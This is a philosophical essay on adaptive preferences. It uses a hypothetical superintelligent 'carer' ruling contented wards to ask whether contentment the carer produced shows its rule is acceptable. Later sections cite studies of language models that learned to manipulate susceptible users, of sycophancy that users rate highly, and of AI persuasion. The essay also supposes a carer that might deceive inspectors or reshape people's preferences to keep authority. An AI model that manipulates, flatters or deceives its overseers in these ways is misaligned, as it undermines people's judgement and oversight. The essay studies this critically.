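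Whether it is covert depends on how the carer raised her. Suppose that her school used only stories in which councils end in brawls, so that the children would grow up disliking councils. Ruth thinks she dislikes them because they are quarrelsome, when really she dislikes them because somebody picked the stories. She could hardly learn this and keep the same dislike for the same reason, so she fails. Now suppose that the carer tells every child, at twelve, how it chooses the lessons and what it hopes they will lead to, and that the children go on not minding. Nothing is covert, and Ruth passes. A carer can therefore shape its wards as thoroughly as it likes, provided that its methods also work in the open. (In 2011 Colburn left open whether the absence of covert influence is enough for independence. The 2015 definition seems to make it enough for authenticity.)

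Colburn allows one case in which covert methods may be acceptable. Someone who has failed to change her character by ordinary effort might knowingly submit to an expert in hidden persuasion. If Edith still missed the council at seventy-five, she could ask the carer to rid her of the wish by any means it chose. Her contentment would then result from her own informed decision, though she could not make that decision for Ruth.

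Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replied that Colburn had not shown that anything is wrong with preferences formed covertly. He suspected Colburn of confusing what causes a preference with what justifies it, and he distinguished how someone got a preference from why she keeps it. A man might have started reading novels as a boy because his father called certain books forbidden and left them on a low shelf, a trick that would have failed if the boy had seen through it. If he reads novels forty years later because he loves them, it would be odd to tell him that this love is not his own.

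Bruckner's own test, as Breakey describes it, counts an adaptive preference as rational if its holder would stand by it after thinking it over. She need not have acquired the preference autonomously, so long as she could autonomously retain it. In 2011 Bruckner added that she should reflect on both the content of the preference and the process that produced it. He also reported that Colburn, who had refereed his article, seemed sympathetic to a change along these lines, under which hidden influence matters only if the person would repudiate the preference on learning of the influence.

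Owen, Hannah and Edith all pass easily. Ruth already thought about the content of her preference when the visitor told her that her life was going badly. If she reads the carer's file and is not bothered by it, she passes too.

### What the wish is for

Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) is mainly about development work, where outsiders often meet people who seem to accept terrible conditions. Khader proposes that they should be suspicious of a preference if it meets three conditions:

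1. It is inconsistent with basic flourishing.
2. The person formed it in conditions that do not favour flourishing.
3. She could probably be brought to change it by examining it and living in better conditions.

A mother who always eats last and least, and thinks this is right even when there is enough food for everyone, might meet all three conditions. Khader does not claim that such a woman lacks autonomy, and wants outsiders to reason with her rather than overrule her.

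Under the third condition, Hannah's preference does not count as deformed. Ramps and better buses would please her without making her want the cure, although people who think that nobody can flourish without being able to walk would expect her to change her mind if her circumstances improved. Owen's preference does not count as deformed either, because people can flourish without playing in an orchestra.

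Ruth has most of what anyone would count as part of basic flourishing. Being able to overrule or dismiss the carer might also be part of it, as Nussbaum's list of central capabilities implies. Ruth's preference would then meet the first two conditions, and whether it counts as deformed would depend on whether living in a self-governing town would change her mind.

Edith does worse than Ruth here, which is surprising, since she was much better informed. She voted for the carer while her street was dangerous, and she would probably have kept the council if it could have made the street safe. If control is part of basic flourishing, she seems to meet all three conditions. A defender of the test can answer that Edith never preferred to do without control but gave it up to get safety, as people in bad situations often give up one part of a decent life to secure another.

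Natalie Stoljar, in *Autonomy and the Feminist Intuition* (2000), asks which norms a preference expresses. She discusses the sociologist Kristin Luker's interviews with women in California who had risked pregnancy, although they knew about contraception and did not want a child. Some had avoided contraception partly because they thought it improper for a woman to plan for sex. The women had weighed the pros and cons, as people do in other decisions, and could pass most procedural tests of autonomy. Stoljar thinks many readers will still feel that they were not autonomous. In her view, the best explanation is that the women had absorbed a false and oppressive norm about how women should behave.

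Ruth may also have absorbed a norm, roughly that the larger matters are the carer's business. Stoljar's test depends on whether this norm is oppressive. Republicans will say it is, because it teaches people to accept a master, while welfarists will say it isn't, because nobody is worse off for believing it. Both can accept the test without changing their opinions. The test is more useful for telling wards apart, since Edith knew she had a right to a say, while her friend Arthur thought humans had none.

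Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, applies the moral standard to the causes of a preference. He suggests that preferences are not autonomous when unjust conditions have shaped them in the appropriate way. Suppose Hannah says she never cared for the theatre, but in fact she lost interest because no theatre in her city had a ramp. On this view, her indifference is not autonomous. That seems right, and it gives no reason to doubt what she says about the cure. In Ruth's case, we would again have to decide first whether the town is unjust.

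In *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, Terlazzo judges whether a preference is autonomous by the options the person had. Two equally devout nuns might live identical lives, though one took her vows at thirty, after working as an engineer, and the other entered the convent at twelve because her parents sent her. Terlazzo can say that the second woman was not autonomous enough without denying that someone could choose a nun's life autonomously. Ruth is like the second nun, because she could not stay in her house, choose another school or leave. We can say this without claiming that her way of life is bad or that she is wrong to like it. Nora, whose carer lets her refuse a house and leave town, would come closer to meeting Terlazzo's standard.

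Someone still has to decide which options a person must have. If the list includes dismissing the carer, every ward fails the test, however many other options they have. Edith's result is also uncertain, because her only options were a dangerous street and a permanent carer, which is a poor range for anyone.

| The preference fails if | Ruth, raised as a ward | Edith, who chose the carer | Hannah, content with her disability | Owen, who gave up the orchestra |
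| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| closed options changed it without the person noticing | Passes if she never wanted a say | Passes | Passes if she never longed to walk | Passes |
| the person rejects how it developed | Passes if she can reflect properly | Passes | Passes | Passes now, but not at twenty-five |
| its explanation has to stay hidden from her | Passes if the carer's methods work in the open | Passes | Passes | Passes |
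| she would not endorse it on reflection | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| it conflicts with basic flourishing, arose in bad conditions and would change in better ones | Passes unless control belongs to basic flourishing and she would come to want it | Doubtful if control belongs to basic flourishing | Passes | Passes |
| it expresses an oppressive norm | Depends on whether the carer's rule is oppressive | Passes | Passes unless she thinks disabled people should expect less | Passes |
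| the person lacked acceptable options | Fails | Doubtful | Depends on her country | Passes |

### A smooth upbringing

Ruth passes Bruckner's test, and a careful carer could ensure that she also passed Elster's, Christman's and Colburn's. All four tests depend on finding some conflict in the person. Tom's earlier wish conflicts with his later one, and the filmgoer's account of her craving conflicts with the truth about it. If the carer did its work early, openly and well, Ruth has no such conflict, because the carer shaped both her wishes and the standards by which she judges them.

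Dworkin held that people are autonomous when they can reflect on their desires and accept or change them in light of higher-order preferences, which are preferences about which desires to have. Marilyn Friedman answered with the example of a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband. The woman strongly wishes not to wash the dishes, and wishes just as strongly not to have such disobedient wishes. On Dworkin's account, she becomes more autonomous by suppressing the rebellious wish. Friedman thought she might instead become more autonomous by giving up the wish to be rid of it. Colburn adds that the wish to be obedient may itself have come from adapting to a society that offers independent women very little.

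Friedman's wife at least has a rebellious wish that we can side with. Ruth has none.

If we required that nobody else had shaped a person's powers of reflection, no one would pass, since everyone learned to think from somebody. Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, worries that requirements for deeper reflection appear to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. A strict ban on hidden influence would rule out a good deal of normal family life. Parents praise violin practice more warmly than they feel, and invite over children they hope their own will befriend. The father with the low shelf differs from them only in being more systematic.

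A supporter of procedural tests can say that the carer does far more of this than any parent. It chose the school, the stories, the neighbours and possibly the husband, and no aunt or schoolfriend who disagreed with it had comparable influence. This is a real difference, because most people grow up under several conflicting influences and can use one to question another. But none of the four procedural tests measures this difference directly. To include it, we would have to say how many rival influences a child should meet, which is close to Terlazzo's requirement about options.

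### Taking Hannah's word

Substantive tests do not have this problem, because we can still ask whether a person has enough to eat or a say in her affairs, however thoroughly someone else has shaped her reflection. But they allow outsiders to set aside what she sincerely says. Elizabeth Barnes's *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) shows that this happens to disabled people. They often say that they are content and would not choose to be otherwise, and others dismiss this as adaptation. The more serenely Hannah speaks about her life, the better adapted they think she is, so nothing she says can count in her favour.

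Barnes objects that the diagnosis assumes what it is meant to show. People also get used to being tall, or to having six brothers and sisters, and nobody doubts them for that reason when they say they like it. We call contentment adaptive when we already believe that what people are content with is bad for them. That belief needs an argument that doesn't depend on the diagnosis, and the people who live with the condition are an obvious source of evidence about it.

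A welfarist can use this argument to defend Ruth. Her critics are confident that a life without control is worse, and when she says that her life is fine, they explain her opinion away. They may be making the same mistake as the stranger who pities Hannah. Philosophers who write lists of capabilities tend to care about politics more than most people do, so they may well overrate it.

Ruth's testimony differs from Hannah's in two important ways. Hannah has heard all her life that she is badly off and disagrees, whereas Ruth has always heard that she is well off and agrees. Some people also become disabled as adults and can compare both lives, while nobody of Ruth's age in the town has lived under any other arrangement. Still, Barnes's argument is at least a reason to ask Ruth what she values about her life before deciding what is wrong with it.

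Hannah's case also shows that depending on others does not by itself deform a preference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the complaint that autonomy is a bad ideal because it overlooks social relationships and dependency. Suppose Hannah needs an assistant every morning to get out of bed and dress. She is more dependent than Ruth, who can dress herself. But Hannah hired the assistant, directs her work, and can replace her, so Hannah is not a ward.

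### Whether adaptation is what matters

In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017), Dale Dorsey accepts that many adaptive preferences may be defective, but he denies that being adaptive is what makes them defective.

A child who gives up wanting to fly has adapted to what is possible, and so has a woman who puts up with beatings because she has nowhere else to go, but only the woman's situation is troubling. A rich man could leave his violent wife tomorrow but stays because he believes he deserves the violence. He hasn't adapted to a lack of options, but his preference is just as troubling. The problem in these cases seems to be the violence, or a false belief about what somebody deserves, and neither depends on adaptation.

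If Dorsey is right, critics of Ruth's town have to do more than call her preference adaptive. They have to say that she doesn't know enough about self-rule, that the carer manipulated her, or that lacking control is bad for her whether or not she minds. The carer could fix the first problem by teaching her more, and could avoid the second by being open with the next generation of children. The third complaint doesn't depend on how Ruth came to have her wishes, and it applies just as much to Edith, who chose the carer with full knowledge. The tests may give such mixed results about Ruth because several of them were designed to detect a bad history, while many critics object to her present situation.

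Adaptation can still be a warning sign on Dorsey's argument. If nobody who lacks a thing seems to want it, and nobody who has it would give it up, that is a reason to look more closely at what the people who lack it know and who taught them.

### The generation that changes over

All the tests so far treat a preference as permanently sound or unsound. In a separate article about well-being, Terlazzo argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from one point in her life and good for her from another. Her argument relies on transformative experiences, which change what people care about as well as what they know. Such an experience can leave someone with an adaptive preference for something that is now better for her than the alternatives, even though her earlier self would have been better off with a different experience. Terlazzo argues that both claims hold on all the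 most widely defended theories of well-being.

Coming permanently under a carer's rule could easily be a transformative experience. Suppose that when Edith voted at fifty, two futures were open to her. In one, she becomes a ward and gradually comes to like it. In the other, the town keeps its council and takes the carer on as an adviser, the streets become safe almost as quickly, and she gradually comes to like that. At eighty, as a ward, she would hate to go back to meetings, and her life is better for her than self-rule would now be. The other future may still have been the better one for her at fifty.

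Before the vote, the carer's supporters can truthfully tell voters that they will get used to being wards. But the voters would get used to the other future too, so this gives them no reason to prefer wardship. They should compare the two futures by what matters to them when they vote, and by anything they would go on valuing in both.

Restoring the council six months after the vote would mostly please people. After thirty years it would distress many of them, and the carer could refuse out of real concern for their welfare. The handover could therefore become the best arrangement for the people who chose it, even if choosing it was a mistake. People with doubts would do well to insist on a trial period that ends before they have settled in, with the council returning automatically unless they vote for the handover again.

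Ruth has never wanted a different life. Her parents could have raised her in a self-governing town, but as a baby she had no wishes about it. So if we go by people's wishes, only the generation that lives through the change can make Terlazzo's complaint on their own behalf, and once they have died nobody can. If we go by a list of objective goods, we can still say that Ruth's upbringing led her to the worse of two lives, but we have to defend the list.

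The voters are also choosing for Ruth. Breakey thinks that adapted preferences give real reasons about what may happen to the person who holds them, but not about which opportunities other people should have. Given his own situation, Owen was wise to stop wanting a place in an orchestra, but it would be foolish of him to stop his pupils from auditioning. Similarly, Edith may refuse a council seat at eighty, but she can't justify denying one to Ruth because she no longer misses it herself. Nor is it a reason to deny one to Ruth's grandchildren that Ruth has never missed it.

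## Can contentment count as evidence when the carer produced it?

Even if Ruth's wishes pass every test of authenticity, we may learn very little about whether the arrangement is acceptable when she says again that she doesn't mind living under the carer. If the old man's home had kept him cheerful with pills, his mood might still have been his own, but his daughter would have learned nothing about the home from it.

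### Two towns with the same smiles

Contentment supports the claim that an arrangement is acceptable only if people would be less likely to be content under a bad one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how strong the support is. Let A be the claim that the arrangement in Ruth's town is acceptable, and C the fact that she is content. Then

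P(A given C) = P(C given A) × P(A) / [P(C given A) × P(A) + P(C given not-A) × P(not-A)]

Suppose that before hearing from Ruth we give the arrangement a 0.5 probability of being acceptable. In an ordinary town, perhaps eight people in ten would be content if their arrangement was acceptable, and two in ten if it wasn't. Learning that Ruth is content then raises the probability to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), which is 0.8. Now suppose that the carer can make nearly everyone content either way, so that the chance of contentment is 0.98 if the arrangement is acceptable and 0.95 if it isn't. Her contentment then raises the probability only to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.475), or about 0.51.

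These figures are invented, but the result depends only on their ratio. Contentment is four times as likely under an acceptable arrangement as under a bad one in the ordinary town, but only about 1.03 times as likely in Ruth's town.

A welfarist can object that the carer might have this ability and never use it. Most people could forge a friend's signature, and we still trust the letters we get. That is fair, and the chances should reflect what we think the carer would do. But even a suspicion that it uses the ability weakens the evidence. If we think the carer is equally likely to secure everyone's contentment or to leave their feelings alone, the chances become 0.89 and 0.575, and Ruth's contentment raises our belief to only about 0.61.

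| What we assume about the town | Chance of contentment if acceptable | Chance of contentment if not | Belief after meeting a contented person | Belief after meeting a discontented person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody manages people's contentment | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| The carer may or may not manage it | 0.89 | 0.575 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| The carer secures it either way | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

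The last column shows that a complaint keeps most of its value as evidence. Few people are discontented under a carer that secures contentment, but discontent is still two and a half times as common under a bad arrangement as under an acceptable one. So Tom's campaign at twenty is much stronger evidence than Ruth's not minding at fifty-one.

Surveying thousands of people like Ruth would add up many small pieces of evidence, but it would help only if we knew beforehand how much discontent to expect under acceptable and unacceptable arrangements. In a town of ten thousand, our figures imply about 200 discontented people if the arrangement is acceptable and 500 if it isn't, and a careful survey could tell these apart. But nobody has a set of good and bad superintelligences to learn the real numbers from. A carer that read the survey could also bring the number of discontented people down from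 500 to 200.

A benevolent carer could have a reason to make people content with a bad arrangement. If it had decided to keep final authority, people who missed having a say would be unhappy for nothing, and a kind carer would rather they didn't miss it. An indifferent carer might not bother. The welfarist can answer that a truly benevolent carer would not run a bad arrangement in the first place. That may be right, but then we are relying on the carer's benevolence, and Ruth's contentment adds almost no evidence that the arrangement is acceptable.

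### A smoke alarm with a flat battery

A smoke alarm with a flat battery is silent whether or not the house is on fire, so its silence is no evidence either way. Likewise, our belief about Ruth's town stayed at about 0.5 rather than falling. A critic who says "of course she's content, the carer raised her" has removed a reason for thinking the arrangement acceptable but hasn't given a reason for thinking it bad. To show that it is bad, the critic has to point to something else, such as the capability Ruth lacks or the rights she has never heard of.

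The argument also doesn't work against someone who thinks, as the old man's son did, that contentment is itself the good. If an arrangement is acceptable whenever the people in it are content, a bad town full of contented people is impossible, and our second figure should have been 0 instead of 0.95. Bayes' rule can't refute this view, so one has to argue about what makes a life go well, for instance by asking whether contentment would be just as good if it came from a machine.

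### Acceptance that the power produced

Someone might also say that the probabilities miss the point, because Ruth's acceptance is meant to justify the carer's power and not just to indicate that it does no harm. The English philosopher Bernard Williams dealt with claims of this sort. In *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, a collection that appeared in 2005 after his death, he defends what he calls the critical theory principle: if a coercive power has itself produced people's acceptance of a justification for it, their acceptance doesn't count. He had described the situation more fully in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). Roughly, it has four features:

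1. One party has an advantage over another, especially in power.
2. There is a story that supposedly makes this legitimate, and the stronger party at least professes it.
3. The weaker party generally accepts the story.
4. The basic cause of their accepting it is the stronger party's power.

Williams thought that in such a situation the weaker party's acceptance does nothing to make the arrangement legitimate. His principle leaves open whether something else could make it legitimate, and the argument from probabilities has the same limit.

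Ruth's town plainly has the first three features. The story is that the carer decides kindly and better than any council would, and Ruth believes it. It is harder to say whether the carer's power caused this belief. The carer has never threatened her, but when it moved her house, she could not have stayed. It chose her school, but the school may have given her good reasons to believe the story.

Williams saw that the difficulty lies in deciding when a power has "produced" an acceptance, and education illustrates it well. In a democracy, teachers paid by the government teach children that elections are the fair way to choose a government, in lessons the law requires the children to attend. If this means that the government's power produced their acceptance, then no democracy can appeal to its citizens' support. If only threats and lies count as producing acceptance, then nothing disqualifies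 Ruth's.

I think it helps to ask how likely people would be to accept a story if it were false. A pupil believes that seven eights are fifty-six because an adult with power over her told her so. Her belief is still good evidence, because shopkeepers would soon notice if her school taught fifty-four. Children in a democracy also hear from parents who voted for the losing side, from foreign newspapers and from cousins who emigrated, so a government that taught a false story about itself would have some difficulty getting everyone to accept it. Ruth grew up with hardly any rival influences, and nobody she knows can independently check what she heard. The difference may be smaller than citizens of democracies would like to think, since some of their governments have kept such stories accepted for generations. On this reading, a power has produced people's acceptance to the extent that they would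 have accepted the story whether or not it was true.

Williams also suggested asking whether people would give up a belief if they understood how they came to hold it. This test is close to the procedural tests, and a careful carer could raise Ruth to pass it whether or not the carer's story was true.

### Changing the world or changing the wish

How much we can learn from Ruth's contentment depends on how the carer maintains it. If the carer finds out what troubles people and fixes it, their contentment is excellent evidence that little is wrong. But if the carer makes sure that nothing troubles them, whether or not anything is wrong, their contentment is evidence only that the carer is good at keeping people content. Welfarists therefore need to know whether they can object to a carer that uses the second method.

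Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, discusses this question for preference utilitarianism, the view that an action is right if it satisfies people's preferences as much as possible overall. If Ann wants an apple and has a banana, we can give her an apple or get her to prefer the banana. Preference utilitarians usually have giving her the apple in mind, but their principle counts only how much satisfaction there is, so it favours neither method.

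Changing someone's preference sometimes seems right. As a teenager, Ann longs to be a pop star, but she has a terrible voice that no lessons will improve, so her parents might try to interest her in painting. Years later, she wants to honeymoon in the mountains, her husband wants the sea, and they can afford only one trip. Unless one of them changes their preference, somebody will be disappointed.

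An obvious objection is that people don't want others to tamper with their wishes. At twenty Tom wanted a council, and he probably also wanted to go on wanting it. Zinke answers that this second wish is only another preference, so the carer should first remove Tom's attachment to his convictions, and can then remove the convictions without frustrating him. This is correct under preference utilitarianism, but I doubt that many people would want it done to them.

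Zinke then describes a preference adjustment machine. It deletes every unsatisfied preference and makes the person plugged into it want, as strongly as possible, whatever is actually the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, she will long for it to be even. Plugging everyone in would make everyone as satisfied as possible, so preference utilitarianism seems to imply that we should do it. Zinke thinks many of its supporters will find this hard to accept. They could add a rule that we must try to satisfy people's actual preferences first, and may change them only if this is impossible. But Zinke can't find a reason for this rule within preference utilitarianism. The natural reasons concern autonomy, or being the author of one's own wishes, and these have no value of their own in the theory.

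The rule would forbid what the carer did to Tom if the carer set out to change his mind. The carer might say that Tom's wish for a council was impossible to satisfy, but it was impossible only because the carer had refused. The rule doesn't cover Ruth, because she had no wish about councils that the carer could have satisfied first.

*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, a forum post by St. Jules, suggests another way for welfarists to object. It starts from a pill imagined by Richard Arneson, which would instantly make him lose interest in his spouse, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking, and leave him wanting only such things as sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. He would get plenty of these and be more satisfied over his lifetime. Rawls had objected that a theory that favours such changes makes us "bare persons", ready to drop any attachment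 or loyalty for a more satisfying life.

St. Jules thinks that if Arneson would rather keep his attachments, the pill is worse for him. A critic could reply that people are often wrong about what is good for them. A teenager who refuses to see a dentist is ignoring how she will feel at forty, and we are right to take those later feelings into account. But she will reach forty whatever we do, whereas the feelings that favour the pill will never exist unless Arneson takes it, so we don't neglect them by leaving him alone. A welfarist might instead grant that the pill would be better for Arneson and add a moral rule against forcing it on him. St. Jules finds such a rule puzzling, since it would forbid us to act on someone's behalf even when doing so is better for him.

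This line of thought leads to preference-affecting views, which favour satisfying the preferences people have but are neutral about creating new preferences in order to satisfy them. On such a view, a welfarist can say that the carer harmed Tom if it replaced his wish for a council with a liking for quiet evenings, however much he enjoys them. The carer frustrated no earlier wish of Ruth's, but if it taught her to want a life it was already planning to give her, it can't claim that satisfying this want benefited her.

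Preference-affecting views imply that parents who bring up a child to love music have not, by that alone, done her any good, and most parents would disagree. These views are also neutral about creating happy people, and St. Jules expects them to give less priority to preventing human extinction. That is awkward for welfarists who defend wardship mainly as an alternative to extinction. St. Jules mentions a compromise in which new preferences count for something but must bring a large gain to outweigh the loss of the old ones, though he prefers the pure view. On the compromise, a carer that was good enough at producing satisfaction could still be justified in changing Tom.

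### What a satisfied user shows

Nobody has built a carer like Ruth's, but people already rate AI systems that may be changing what they think. In 2024 Micah Carroll and his colleagues described the general problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Engineers usually score a system's actions with a fixed function, R(s, a), which gives the value of action a in situation s. Carroll's team used R_θ(s, a) instead, where θ stands for the person's current preferences, and let the system's actions change θ as well as s. The system can then raise its score by changing the person as well as the world, as Zinke's preference utilitarian can. The team compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, such as the ones the person started with or the ones she has at each moment. They found that every one either risks encouraging influence that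 people would not want or makes the system too cautious to be very useful.

Later that year Carroll and another group trained language models to win good ratings from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate the users who were susceptible to it, even when these were only 2 per cent of the total, and behaved properly with the rest. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that since AI systems can't avoid shaping preferences, their makers should govern how this happens, so that people's preferences change without manipulation and in ways those people endorse on reflection. They point out that asking about a preference can shape it. People like a medical treatment better when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die. So if the carer wrote the questions, even a survey of wards would help it shape their preferences.

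*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence from real users. The researchers, several of whom work at Anthropic, used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, hand their moral judgements to the assistant, or let it take decisions that ought to reflect their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant might seriously distort someone's picture of reality, made up 0.076 per cent of conversations. Anthropic summarises the rate of severe cases as between one in a thousand and one in ten thousand, depending on the subject.

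The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs were still more pleased than average, but users who had acted on the assistant's advice against their own values, for instance by sending a message it had written to a former partner, were much less pleased.

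This last difference is partly a result of the method, because the researchers often recognised such cases by the user's regret. Still, we would expect it, since people gave low ratings when they had noticed that something was wrong, and someone with a false belief usually hasn't noticed. The study also has larger limits. People choose whether to leave a rating, each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Asking an assistant what to do can also be sensible. The ratings therefore don't show that users were worse off, but a company that went by ratings alone would have had no warning.

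An experiment can show what causes the high ratings. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that eleven AI models approved of what users had done 49 per cent more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives over eight rounds of chat, either with a sycophantic AI, which took their side, or with one that was not sycophantic. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI ended up more convinced that they were in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or repair the damage.

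The preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reports that participants also rated the sycophantic answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the AI 6 to 9 per cent more, and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again. Many described the sycophantic AI as "objective" or "fair", about as often as other participants described the non-sycophantic one that way. However, in the chat experiment the researchers had told the non-sycophantic AI to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some of the preference for the sycophantic AI may therefore just be a dislike of harsh judgement, and a neutral adviser might have done better than either.

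A carer would also need to be able to change people's minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 text conversations in which an AI or a human tried to persuade somebody, mostly about British policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who voted on the topics, were paid to prepare, and could win up to £1,000. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The debaters moved them 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the same AI narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Compared with people who had talked about something else, the AI also increased donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional canvassers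 did.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could say. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as the debaters' own, it made about twelve, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that the other party had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of claims in the conversation that were false.

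This doesn't show that an AI can talk anyone into anything. The participants were paid volunteers discussing policy, not whether they minded how their own lives were going. When the researchers contacted them again in September 2026, five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. But they had talked for only about fourteen minutes, while Ruth has lived with her carer for fifty-one years, and Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

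None of these systems is a carer, and their users can stop using them, so the studies don't justify putting the chance of contentment under a bad arrangement at 0.95. They do, however, make it hard to defend leaving it at 0.2.

### Getting the evidence back

We can learn something from Ruth's contentment only in circumstances where she would probably not be content, or not stay content, if the arrangement were bad. Suppose that wards could leave for a year, with money, a house waiting for them in a self-governing town, and help with coming home. Perhaps nine in ten contented wards would return permanently if the arrangement at home was acceptable, and four in ten if it wasn't. If Ruth is content, leaves and returns permanently, our belief that the arrangement is acceptable rises from 0.5 to about 0.70, even if we keep the figures of 0.98 and 0.95 for contentment.

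People's choice to stay is evidence that the care is acceptable only if they can really leave. A woman whose husband, friends and choir are all in one town may stay because of them, even under a much worse carer. We also have to count the people who leave. Otherwise a town could look happy only because everyone who disliked it had been driven away.

Comparing towns could show whether contentment changes with the conditions people live under. Ruth and Nora both give their lives nine out of ten, although Nora can refuse a house and leave town, and Ruth can't. One such pair shows little, but if hundreds of pairs gave the same result, either satisfaction scores don't reflect this freedom or it makes no difference to people. We could find out which by looking at towns whose people lost or gained this freedom within living memory. If contentment fell when carers took it away, then gradually returned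 to nine within a few years, a high score would mostly show that people had had time to settle.

Dissent has to be open as well as safe. Ruth's neighbours, unlike Colonel Lloyd's slaves, can complain without being punished. But a carer that can win over each critic in an evening doesn't need to punish any of them. People learn less from the absence of a protest movement if every protester has had a long private talk with the carer. A rule that the carer may answer critics only in public would help, because the critics' friends could then hear its arguments and answer them. It would also help to limit the carer as Hackenburg and colleagues limited their AI, so that it is no more persuasive than a well-prepared human.

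Judges whom the carer did not shape would be better still, such as people who grew up in self-governing towns and have no stake in the result. The carer should not choose them, and they should write down their opinion of the town before the carer can talk to them. If they found little wrong, we could take this as better support for the arrangement than the contentment of everyone born there.

If superintelligences ran every town, someone who had grown up under one might still be able to judge another as an outsider, so long as the superintelligences were independent of one another. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written partly by researchers at several AI companies, argues that AI should help people to flourish. It recommends many legitimate centres of oversight, and it distinguishes guidance that people have authorised from goals that somebody has set for them.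 But even independent carers may share faults, such as a preference for being in charge, and people from carer-run towns would probably not notice these.

The carer would have to allow all of this, and whether it agreed would be informative. A carer that knew its arrangement was bad would have a reason to refuse, though a clever enough one might agree and then deceive the inspectors.

A benevolent carer has its own reason to doubt that contentment it produced shows its care is acceptable. It knows what it did to make people content, but if it is unsure whether people need to govern themselves, it can't find out by asking those it raised, because it would learn hardly more from their answers than we do. It would have to leave some town alone, answer the residents' questions when they asked, and see what they thought of life under its care in the next town.

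## Would people without control be content?

Ruth is content by assumption. To defend wardship in general, a welfarist needs most real people to feel as she does, and there is reason to doubt that they would. According to self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, people everywhere need autonomy, competence and close relationships. A carer could help its wards with competence and relationships and still leave them listless or resentful because they lack autonomy.

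The theory is more compatible with wardship than it sounds. Deci and Ryan say a person acts autonomously when she endorses what she is doing, even if somebody else proposed it, so autonomy in their sense doesn't require independence. Ruth goes along with the carer willingly, so her need for autonomy may be met. To find out whether most people would be like her, we have to look at how people with little control feel.

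### How free people feel

Since 1981, researchers for the World Values Survey have asked people in dozens of countries to rate, from 1 to 10, how much freedom of choice and control they feel they have over the way their lives turn out. The answers measure perceived rather than actual control.

Ronald Inglehart and three colleagues used surveys of this kind in *Development, Freedom, and Rising Happiness* (2008). They found that happiness rose between 1981 and 2007 in 45 of the 52 countries with enough data, contrary to many researchers' belief that a nation's happiness always returns to a fixed level. They concluded that economic growth, democracy and growing tolerance had made people happier by making them feel freer. Because they followed the same countries over time, lasting differences between countries can't explain the result. But a lot else changed in those countries over twenty-six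 years, and a carer could provide growth and tolerance without democracy.

In *Happiness, freedom and control*, Verme (2009) found that people's answers to the same question about choice and control predicted their satisfaction with life better than their health, income, job or marriage did. He also argued that people who think their lives depend on their own effort and skill value freedom of choice more than people who put things down to fate. This might help to explain Ruth. The larger matters in her town do depend on someone else, so a child who grew up there might care less about choosing.

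Fischer and Boer (2011), in *What Is More Important for National Well-Being*, compared countries by their values rather than by how free people said they felt. They pooled published studies covering 420,599 people in 63 countries, each of whom had filled in a standard questionnaire on distress, anxiety or burnout. A country's individualism consistently predicted its people's well-being better than its wealth did. According to HealthDay's *Freedom More Important to Happiness Than Wealth, Study Finds*, where wealth had an effect by itself, the effect disappeared once the analysis included individualism.

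This is weaker evidence about wards than the article's title suggests. Individualism here is an index of national values, such as how far a society encourages people to have their own ideas and enjoy themselves. Ruth's town might score high on it. One of the index's three sets of scores, Inglehart's, is based partly on whether people call themselves happy, so the index probably overlaps slightly with what Fischer and Boer were trying to predict. The pattern also has exceptions. Medical Xpress' *Money can't buy happiness* (2011) quotes them as saying that in some of the most individualistic societies, such as the United States, more independence from family seems to go with more stress.

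### What a coefficient can show

The most recent figures come from the World Happiness Report, in which *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) analyses Gallup surveys from 155 countries. Respondents place themselves on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. The paper then predicts each country's average from six factors. One of them, "freedom to make life choices", is the share of people who say they are satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives.

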